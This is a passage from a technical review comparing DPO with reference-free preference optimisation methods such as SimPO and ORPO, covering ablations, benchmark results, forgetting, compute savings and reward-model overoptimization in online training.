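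A small learning rate limits this movement. Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at every step. One pass through about 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes fewer than 500 steps, so even at their highest rate, 10⁻⁶, no weight should move by much more than 0.0005. Billions of these tiny changes can still add up to a large change in the output.

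Çağatan and Akgün tested how much the learning rate matters by training Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. At 10⁻⁶, a rate at which DPO works well, SimPO overoptimised with every margin they tried, and larger margins made the overoptimisation worse. SimPO performed well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They describe the learning rate as an anchor. But the safe rate depends on the model and the data, and they note that one successful SimPO configuration for Llama 3 used a higher learning rate than DPO.

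Stopping early limits movement in the same way, and DPO needs this limit too. When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for five passes, HyPO's penalty on the policy's own responses kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did. Extra supervised fine-tuning before DPO does not replace the limit. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the preferred responses still fell by 12.20.

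An added likelihood term works differently because it depends on the preferred response's probability, not just on a ratio. In the three-response example with β = 1, the CPO loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The ORPO loss with λ = 0.1, treating each response as a single token, is lowest at about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Both losses therefore determine the probability of z, but they set it to zero even if z is the best answer. In practice, the starting weights and short training keep the policy far from these minima.

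The supervised term counteracts displacement. Adding it to DPO prevented the fall in refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment, although filtering the pairs raised the rates more. Meng and colleagues found that nearly every method except ORPO consistently lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems in at least one setting, and they think ORPO avoided this mainly because of its supervised term.

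The weight of the term is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues examined weights from 0.01 to 10 for a single pair, with β = 0.1. At 0.1 or less, the combined loss still had DPO's problem, and at 10 it pulled the policy far from the reference. They instead propose replacing π(y_l|x) in the DPO loss with a mixture of the policy and the reference. If the reference has a weight of one half, the mixture can never fall below half of the reference's probability for y_l. The preferred response then keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss on the pair never rises. This floor requires a reference model, so it can't be applied directly to SimPO or ORPO.

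| | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting model | Fine-tuned model, which is also the reference | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained or fine-tuned model |
| When the preference signal from a pair fades | After a set change from the reference | After a set lead in average log-probability | After a set lead in log-odds |
| Direct support for the preferred response | None | None | Likelihood term |
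| Penalty on the policy's own responses | None | None | None |

All three methods depend on small steps and limited training. Meng and colleagues got better results with ORPO when they started from the fine-tuned checkpoint used for the other methods instead of a pretrained model, so ORPO's likelihood term does not remove the need for a good starting point.

### How much protection DPO had to lose

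RLHF penalizes the policy for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. DPO does not apply this penalty to responses outside the data, so dropping the reference from a DPO-style loss removes no protection against them. Under either loss, mainly the starting weights keep the probabilities of those responses from drifting.

DPO keeps the reference's odds between the compared responses, which the bare loss discards, and this gives unseen responses some indirect protection. In the three-response example, DPO has to change the pair's log-ratio by log 3 = 1.10 to reach its minimum, while the bare loss has to change it by log 12 = 2.48. In a network with shared weights, the larger change is likely to disturb other responses more. This may help explain why SimPO failed on Pythia 1B at a learning rate where DPO did not. But when the starting model already ranks a pair correctly,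 the bare loss can need the smaller change, so the advantage depends on the data. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization in offline training, and the displacement results support at least the claim that it is not sufficient.

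## Offline experiments comparing the two kinds of method

All the experiments in this section are offline, meaning that the researchers fixed the preference comparisons before training began. In the experiments that introduced SimPO, it beat DPO on chat benchmarks. But besides dropping DPO's reference model, SimPO divides by response length and adds a margin. Experiments that remove only the reference model mostly favour keeping it.

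### SimPO's original tests

Meng and colleagues compared methods in four settings. In the two Base settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on example conversations, then trained them on the UltraFeedback pairs. In the two Instruct settings, they started from instruction-tuned versions released by the models' developers. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled five new responses from the starting model and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

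The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's response to each question with its own, and the win rate is the share of questions on which it picks the trained model's response. GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long responses, so the table shows length-controlled win rates (in per cent), which estimate and remove this bias.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
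|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, its lead was 6.2 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, within the margin of error. These models were small even in 2024, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the methods.

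The hyperparameter search may have favoured SimPO slightly. The published ranges allow 48 combinations of learning rate, β and γ for SimPO but 12 of learning rate and β for DPO, and Meng and colleagues reported the best result for each method.

Meng and colleagues also measured how far the policies had moved from the starting model. SimPO's KL divergence from that model stayed fairly small, although nothing in its loss limits it. Raising β reduced the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO. On Mistral-Base, smaller values of β gave better AlpacaEval scores despite the larger divergence, perhaps because the reference was weak. However, they measured the divergence on preferred responses from held-out data, so we learn little about the responses the policies generate. The small divergence therefore does not rule out the degeneration they warn about.

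The original evidence for ORPO was weaker. Hong and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with ORPO that had a raw win rate of 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr β, which other researchers had trained from Mistral 7B with DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one point. In Hong and colleagues' own runs, Phi-2 won 0.8% of comparisons after DPO and 6.4% after ORPO, and they could not evaluate the responses Llama-2 produced after DPO. These DPO results are so poor that there was probably a problem in the set-up.

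On a dialogue dataset, a reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's in 42% of cases for a 125-million-parameter OPT model and 71% for a 1.3-billion-parameter one. ORPO's responses to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's. For Phi-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DPO's. A method without a reference model, such as ORPO, does not necessarily produce the variety we might expect from an entropy bonus.

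### Changing only the prior

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference most cleanly. On Mistral 7B, they compared DPO, the same loss without a reference, and a version that uses a prior that ignores the prompt. None of the three used a margin, length normalisation or a supervised term. The table gives each method's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score at its best β.

| Loss | Prior | Score | Tokens per response |
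|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 7.57 | 205 |
| DPO | Fine-tuned model, given the prompt | 16.25 | 359 |
| Prompt-free prior | Fine-tuned model, without the prompt | 13.63 | 389 |
| Bare loss | Uniform over responses | 12.84 | 745 |

Removing the reference costs 3.4 points, although the bare loss still improves on the starting model.

The prompt-free prior prevents nearly all of the extra length but raises the score by only 0.8 points over the bare loss. This suggests that DPO's reference also helps by indicating which answers suit which prompts. The evidence is weak, because Meng and colleagues report standard errors of about one point for win rates of this size, so a difference of 0.8 could easily be noise.

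Liu and colleagues also looked at the token that ends a response. Training with the bare loss lowered this token's probability more than DPO did, but produced a smaller difference between its probabilities at the ends of preferred and rejected responses.

After training, the model with the bare loss gave the better of two held-out responses the higher probability in 69.7% of pairs, compared with 60.5% for DPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that SimPO writes better responses because it ranks held-out pairs more accurately, but here the more accurate model wrote worse responses. In their own experiments, too, higher accuracy did not always come with better responses. As they increased the margin γ, ranking accuracy kept rising, while the AlpacaEval score rose at first and then fell.

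### Length normalisation and the margin

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's additions one at a time, and later added each one to DPO. Together, these runs let us compare losses that differ only in whether they use a reference model.

| Loss | Reference | Length normalisation | Margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with normalisation | Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
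| DPO with margin | Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO without normalisation | No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The reference helps in three of the four comparisons. For losses with a margin but no normalisation, it adds 3.3 points on Mistral-Base and 3.9 on Mistral-Instruct, close to the 3.4-point gain in Liu and colleagues' test. For losses with normalisation but no margin, it adds 4.2 points on Mistral-Base but lowers the score by 9.2 points on Mistral-Instruct.

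Length normalisation raised DPO's score by 5.9 points on Mistral-Base, where preferred and rejected responses differ a lot in length. The exception is Mistral-Instruct, where it lowered the score by 5.1 points. This drop is hard to explain because preferred and rejected responses have similar lengths there, so we would expect normalisation to make little difference. The cause could be a poor choice of β for the normalised loss, since dividing by length changes the scale of β.

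SimPO depends most on length normalisation. Removing it lowers the score by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, whereas removing the margin lowers it by 4.7 and 1.2. Shorter responses do not fully explain the benefit, because on Mistral-Instruct the model trained without normalisation produced slightly shorter responses than SimPO but scored much lower.

The correlation between length and average log-probability is also a poor predictor of how long a model's responses are. DPO's correlation was higher than SimPO's, yet its responses on AlpacaEval were shorter in three of the four settings.

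Zhao and colleagues repeated some of these ablations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they added length normalisation to DPO and chose a new β, the length-controlled score rose from 41.9 to 44.3 and the responses became about 10% shorter. The Allen Institute for AI tried both SimPO and length-normalised DPO while developing its Tülu 3 models in 2024, and chose length-normalised DPO.

Mixing the reference with a constant margin may help, but the measured differences are too small and too inconsistent between judges to show that it does. When Zhao and colleagues added the mixture to length-normalised DPO, the length-controlled score rose from 44.3 to 47.5 with GPT-4 as judge, but only from 61.4 to 61.9 with Llama 3 70B. Their complete method also weights pairs by how uncertain the reference model is. Removing the mixture from that method lowered the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 as judge and raised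 it by 0.7 with Llama.

### The supervised term

ORPO does poorly in most independent tests, but its lack of a reference model does not seem to be the cause. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) separated ORPO's components on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one model from the pretrained checkpoint with the original loss, and another with supervised fine-tuning first and then the odds-ratio term alone.

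| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ORPO, with supervised term | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO, with supervised term | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuned | Odds-ratio term alone | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4 |

ORPO without the supervised term matches DPO. A separate fine-tuning stage does not help on its own, since the fine-tuned model that kept the supervised term scored lowest of the four. Gorbatovski and colleagues then multiplied the log-odds by a tuned coefficient β, as DPO does with its log-ratios. This added another 3.5 points in a related set-up with more fine-tuning data.

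The supervised term also worsens results with the other losses. Adding it to SimPO lowered the length-controlled score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 53.7 to 41.4 in Meng and colleagues' experiments, and adding it to length-normalised DPO lowered the score from 44.3 to 39.9 in Zhao and colleagues'. A likely reason is that the term trains the model to imitate the dataset's preferred responses, which may be little better than what the model can already write.

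This changes how to interpret ORPO's low scores, because comparing its published loss with DPO is largely a comparison between imitation and preference learning. But dropping the supervised term loses the convenience of training in one stage.

### Sensitivity to β and other settings

DPO depends heavily on β. Liu and colleagues tried five values on two models, with these length-controlled scores:

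| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate |

The best values of β are 5 to 10 times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. Halving β from its best value makes both models much worse. Going from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the Mistral model's score by 3.9 points, and going from 0.02 to 0.01 drops Tulu 2 below its starting score.

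This sensitivity can reverse a ranking. On the length-controlled measure, Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1, scores 13.4 and ORPO's Mistral model scores 14.7, but Liu and colleagues' DPO model, trained with β = 0.01, scores 16.25. ORPO's reported lead therefore depended on a poor β for DPO. However, Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard and did not retrain or retune the model, so the comparison does not establish which method is better.

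SimPO has two settings of this kind, and good values vary widely. In Meng and colleagues' four experimental setups, the required lead per token, γ/β, ranges from 0.12 nats on Mistral-Instruct to 0.8 on Mistral-Base. When they later used better preference labels for Llama 3, they chose β = 10 and γ = 3, far outside the ranges they recommend. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes a replacement for SimPO mainly because β and γ are so hard to set. Its loss has a single setting, which developers can calculate before training from the gaps between the two responses' scores.

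The comparison also depends on the number of passes through the data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, going from one pass to three, with some retuning, raised DPO's score from 38.0 to 43.7 but SimPO's only from 48.0 to 48.4. Comparing the two after a single pass therefore favours SimPO.

### Comparing results across papers

Several studies use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results show how much scores depend on the set-up. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports a rerun of DPO and SimPO on this model. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4 as judge.

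| Experiment | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, original labels | 40.3 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, better labels | 48.2 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass | 38.0 | 48.0 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three passes | 43.7 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | 41.8 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 37.7 |

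DPO's length-controlled score varies by about 10 points, although the method, the starting model and the benchmark are the same. ORPO's varies more, from 22.9 in Zhao and colleagues' test to 38.1 with Meng and colleagues' better labels. Someone who took DPO's score from the second row and SimPO's from the last would conclude that DPO is 4 points better, even though SimPO scores higher in both experiments.

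Much of the variation in results comes from the preference labels, the number of passes over the data, and the choice of β and learning rate. Differences in evaluation add to it. The untrained model scores 26.0 in one study and 22.9 in another, and some papers report raw win rates while others report length-controlled ones. We can therefore compare the methods only within a single experiment.

In each row, SimPO has the higher length-controlled score, by 2 to 10 points. The raw win rates are much closer, and DPO's is higher in the last row. DPO's responses were longer in all five experiments, so SimPO's advantage on this model is largely that it wins about as often with shorter responses. The pattern was the same in the 2026 rerun on Gemma 2 9B, where DPO had the higher raw win rate (70.4 against 66.1) and SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate (73.1 against 66.9).

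Language models judged these tests. Meng and colleagues also entered their SimPO-trained Gemma model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models. It ranked 25th and the original Gemma ranked 36th, which confirms that people liked the result of the training. Meng and colleagues did not report a ranking for a DPO-trained version, so the votes do not show whether DPO would have done as well.

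### Methods tuned on equal terms

Gorbatovski and colleagues started every method from the same fine-tuned model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They used ORPO without its supervised term. On a simple task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 91.2% of the time after training with DPO, 91.6% with SimPO and 90.2% with ORPO. Before preference training, the figure for the fine-tuned model was 35.6%.

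On the harder Arena-Hard questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.5 when trained with SimPO, 20.9 with ORPO and 19.0 with DPO. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 points in each direction and overlap, so these results do not show which method is best.

Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than whether it used a reference. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, even when the gap is already large. On the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise methods, two with a reference and two without, scored higher than all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70.

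The reference did seem to help when the starting model had seen little fine-tuning data. With 1% to 5% of the full set of about 208,000 conversations, DPO and IPO (another pairwise method with a reference) did better than SimPO and ORPO. With 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-set score. One possible explanation is that a barely tuned model ranks many pairs badly, and a loss without a reference has to change such a model more than DPO does, but Gorbatovski and colleagues do not test this.

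The pattern is similar outside chat. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a preliminary test in which models write Amazon reviews in a particular user's style and are scored on overlap with the user's real review. ORPO and several other alternatives did not consistently beat DPO, and in some cases did noticeably worse.

### Using a stronger reference

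Unlike SimPO and ORPO, DPO can use a reference model other than the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger reference models. The table shows the best length-controlled score for each combination.

| Model being trained | Before training | Starting model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
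| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A better reference can therefore add as much as 4 points, but only if it suits the model being trained. Llama 3 70B is by far the strongest model in the table, scoring 34.4 by itself, but it was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be similar to the model being trained. The two Mistral models come from the same family, and Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned Llama 2. The models don't need to share a tokeniser, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 have different ones.

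With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, 50 to 100 times the best value when the starting model was the reference. A β this large keeps the policy's odds between two responses close to the reference's, so the gain may come largely from imitating a better model and less from the comparisons. The trained Mistral model scored 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, which is consistent with this explanation.

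### Mathematics, knowledge and safety

Preference training for chat can damage other abilities, and both kinds of method do so. Meng and colleagues tested their models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Setting | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
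| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

On mathematics, SimPO did about as well as DPO in two settings and 5 to 7 points worse in the other two. ORPO preserved mathematics accuracy best overall, although it also lost about 4 points in each Instruct setting. Its supervised term probably explains its advantage. When Meng and colleagues added this term to SimPO trained on the better labels, mathematics accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, fell by 12 points.

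Factual knowledge declined less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, neither DPO nor SimPO lost as much as 2 points in any of the four settings, but the models saw five worked examples before each question. Users reported that a released SimPO version of Llama 3 had become worse at such tasks, so Meng and colleagues tested it again without examples and with different learning rates.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
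|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The released model scored high on chat but lost 21 points in mathematics and 7 in knowledge. Halving the learning rate avoids nearly all of these losses but lowers the AlpacaEval score by 9 points. This fits the previous section's argument that, without a reference, training needs small steps to keep the model close to where it started. DPO also greatly reduced this model's mathematics score, but we have no results for it across a matching set of learning rates, so we cannot tell which method would score higher at the same level of forgetting.

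Gemma 2 9B behaved very differently. SimPO raised its length-controlled score from 51.1 to 72.4, and DPO raised it to 67.8. Neither method lowered its mathematics score, and each lowered its MMLU score by only half a point. Changing the learning rate made little difference. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the model as well as the loss function.

These experiments used general chat data for training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) instead trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, with the same code, data and optimiser for all methods.

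| Model size | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO is clearly worse on the three smaller models and slightly better on the largest. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter models also differ in that Li trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA made no difference to SimPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal. Still, SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters is only 26 of the 1,319 test problems.

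SimPO's settings may explain its poor results on the small models. Li lists β = 0.1 for the experiments and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. If SimPO used this β, its margin corresponded to a lead of 5 nats per token for the preferred response, at least six times the lead in any of Meng and colleagues' four settings. The weight on each pair would start at σ(0.5) = 0.62 and still be 0.60 after the preferred response had gained a lead of 1 nat per token. Training would then weight every pair almost equally, much like the unweighted loss that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. Because β means something different in each loss, using the same value for every method may not be fair.

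Some of the scores also measure formatting. The low figures for the 3-billion-parameter model come from a strict rule about how to write the final answer. Before training, the model scores 10.7% under this rule and 62.9% under a more flexible one.

Li also compared DPO with 19 other preference losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five runs of each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, scoring 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4% in a separate set of runs, which again suggests that ORPO's strength in mathematics comes from imitation. On MATH, a harder test that Li did not train the models on, five methods including DPO and SimPO scored within 0.6 points of one another.

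Evidence on safety is scarce. Meng and colleagues' nearest measure is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SimPO scored higher than DPO in three of the four settings, by as much as 6 points on Llama-3-Base, and lower on Mistral-Base. But a model can avoid misconceptions and still help with dangerous requests, and the tests included no harmful requests, so they cannot show whether dropping the reference makes a model easier to misuse. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly address safety or honesty, and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness.

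### What dropping the reference saves

For each pair, DPO runs both responses through the policy and the reference model, which takes four forward passes. Dropping the reference model halves this to two, as Hong and colleagues point out. Total computation falls by less, because both methods also run backward passes through the policy to calculate its gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so DPO uses the equivalent of about eight forward passes per pair and a loss without a reference model uses about six, which is 25% less.

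This is close to the 20% reduction in running time that Meng and colleagues measured. Their DPO implementation recalculated the reference model's probabilities during training. If developers calculate them in advance, the reference model's share of the total computation shrinks with each additional pass through the data, to about 10% with three passes.

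## Online training without a reference model

In online training, the policy generates new responses throughout the run and a reward function scores them. The effect of removing the reference model depends on where the reward comes from. If it comes from a model trained on preferences, direct experiments favour keeping a KL penalty, and an entropy bonus does not replace it. Many developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answers, and the policy tends to stay fairly close to the starting model anyway.

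### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses has a flaw that raises the reward model's score. A fixed dataset of 60,000 response pairs contains about 12 such responses, and labellers have already judged them. In online training, the policy generates new responses that no labeller sees. The reward model scores the flawed ones highly, so training makes the flaw more likely. If each round multiplies the flaw's odds by e, 45% of responses have it after nine rounds.

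Online sampling also lets a KL penalty apply to whatever the policy generates. Without a reference model, this penalty is unavailable, but the risk of online sampling remains.

### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the risk by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a small reward model and tracked the gold score, which stood for true quality.

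The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted constants a and b, the curve for reinforcement learning was

R = d·(a − b log d).

R peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where its derivative is zero, and returns to zero at log d = a/b. According to the formula, the policy has therefore lost all its gains once d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

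The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The curve for this method was d·(a − b·d). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score began to decline at a larger divergence. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

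"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in all but one of its reinforcement learning experiments. Adding the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like early stopping. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In this set-up, removing the reference model did little harm as long as training stopped at the right time. The gold model's scores could be used to find that time, but a developer without a gold model would have to keep collecting human judgements.

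Developers can also use new judgements to retrain the reward model. If they divide the same distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how win rates change with KL divergence under offline methods such as DPO. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

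### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

SimPO's loss resembles the one implied by an entropy bonus, so its offline success raises the question of whether an entropy bonus also works online. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which learned to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The two kinds of run had these rewards, where r is the reward model's score:

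KL penalty: r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Entropy bonus: r(x,y) − (β/|y|)·log π(y|x).

Dividing by length in the second formula stops the policy from collecting a larger bonus just by writing more. The coefficient β was 0.05 for the KL penalty and took six values from 0.01 to 0.5 for the entropy bonus. The study covered more than 40 configurations.

| Model | Learning rate | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
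|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimised |
| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Not reported | Stable, better than the fine-tuned model |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimised |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Not reported | Overoptimised, no better than the fine-tuned model |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimised |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Not reported | Stable |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the entropy runs failed at every model size, while the KL runs worked. At 10⁻⁷, the entropy runs worked for the smallest and largest models, but the middle-sized model still failed with all six coefficients.

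Divergence from the starting model was not a reliable sign of overoptimization. It grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B entropy runs without immediate collapse, but similar values at 2.8B accompanied severe overoptimization. A developer therefore could not have found a safe limit on one model and applied it to another.

The divergence between successive versions of the policy stayed bounded in the KL runs but kept growing in the entropy runs. To check whether overly large updates were the cause, Çağatan and Akgün tightened the optimiser's clipping range, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. They reduced this fraction from 20% to 0.01% on the 2.8B model, but the divergence still grew and the overoptimization remained.

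The comparison ran each configuration only once, so chance could partly explain the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst. It covered only one task, with summaries of at most 53 tokens, and used GPT-4o-mini rather than people to judge them. The entropy bonus was also weaker than the KL penalty. For a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient multiplies the log-probability by only 0.01, a fifth of the KL coefficient. A stronger bonus might have behaved differently, although there is reason to doubt it would have helped.

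### What each regulariser pulls towards

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a restoring force from the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from the reference model and pulls it back. The entropy bonus instead increases as the policy's own probability for a response shrinks.

The table applies the two formulas to 50-token summaries, with β = 0.05 for the KL penalty and β = 0.5 for the entropy bonus. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −30 to a good summary and −60 to a bad one that the reward model overrates.

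| Summary | Log-probability under the policy | KL term | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −30 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Bad, before training | −60 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Bad, after some training | −30 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Bad, after more training | −10 | −2.5 | +0.1 |

While the bad summary is rarer than the good one, the entropy term favours it. Once the two are equally likely, the entropy term affects both equally, but the KL term subtracts 1.5 from the bad summary's reward.

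The last row shows that the entropy bonus does counteract one response becoming too common. Because the bonus is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniform prior, it pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution, whereas the KL penalty pulls it towards fluent text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that writes random tokens has an average log-probability of −10.8 and receives a bonus of 5.4 when β = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the good summary. Raising β would favour random text even more.

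In the training records, the bonus rose in runs that overoptimised and fell in stable ones, which fits this account. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that this is a correlation, and a policy that has started to produce strange text for some other reason would also receive a larger bonus.

### Removing the reference or adding the bonus

The entropy runs remove the reference model used in the KL runs and add an entropy bonus. One control separates these changes by setting the bonus to zero on the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The win rate was about the same as with the bonus. The gain over the fine-tuned model therefore came from the reward and small update steps, and required neither the KL penalty nor the entropy bonus.

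At 10⁻⁶, a harmful bonus cannot fully explain the overoptimisation either. Runs with β = 0.01 also overoptimised, even though a policy writing random tokens would gain a bonus of only about 0.1. The missing reference is probably the main cause there, and a large bonus may make the overoptimisation worse.

In another test, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term, which increased the reward for responses to which the policy already assigned high probability. On the 1B model at 10⁻⁶, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 prevented overoptimization, and 0.05 gave a win rate competitive with the KL penalty's. They take this as evidence that the entropy bonus contributes to the instability. But a coefficient of 0.01 restrained the policy too little, which suggests that the reversed term helped by adding a restraint and that removing the bonus alone would not have been enough.

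Rewarding log π can restrain the policy at first because the policy equals the reference at the start of training. The reward is then almost the same as rewarding log π_ref, the part of the KL penalty that a bare entropy bonus lacks. Once the policy has drifted, log π rewards any output to which the policy now assigns high probability, including mistakes.

On the 2.8B model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement. Small coefficients stalled learning and large ones led to overoptimization. This reverses the pattern on the 1B model, where large coefficients stalled learning. The study does not explain the reversal, and with one run per setting we cannot rule out noise.

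### Rewards that a program can check

Training on mathematics problems with known answers needs no reward model, because a program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this removes the main reason for the KL penalty, because a rule for checking answers, unlike a reward model, stays just as accurate when the policy moves away from the reference.

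*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for dropping the KL term. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so a penalty for moving would hinder it. DAPO modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and scores each one relative to the group's average. Starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown attributes this improvement to five other changes, so the result does not measure the effect of dropping the KL term.

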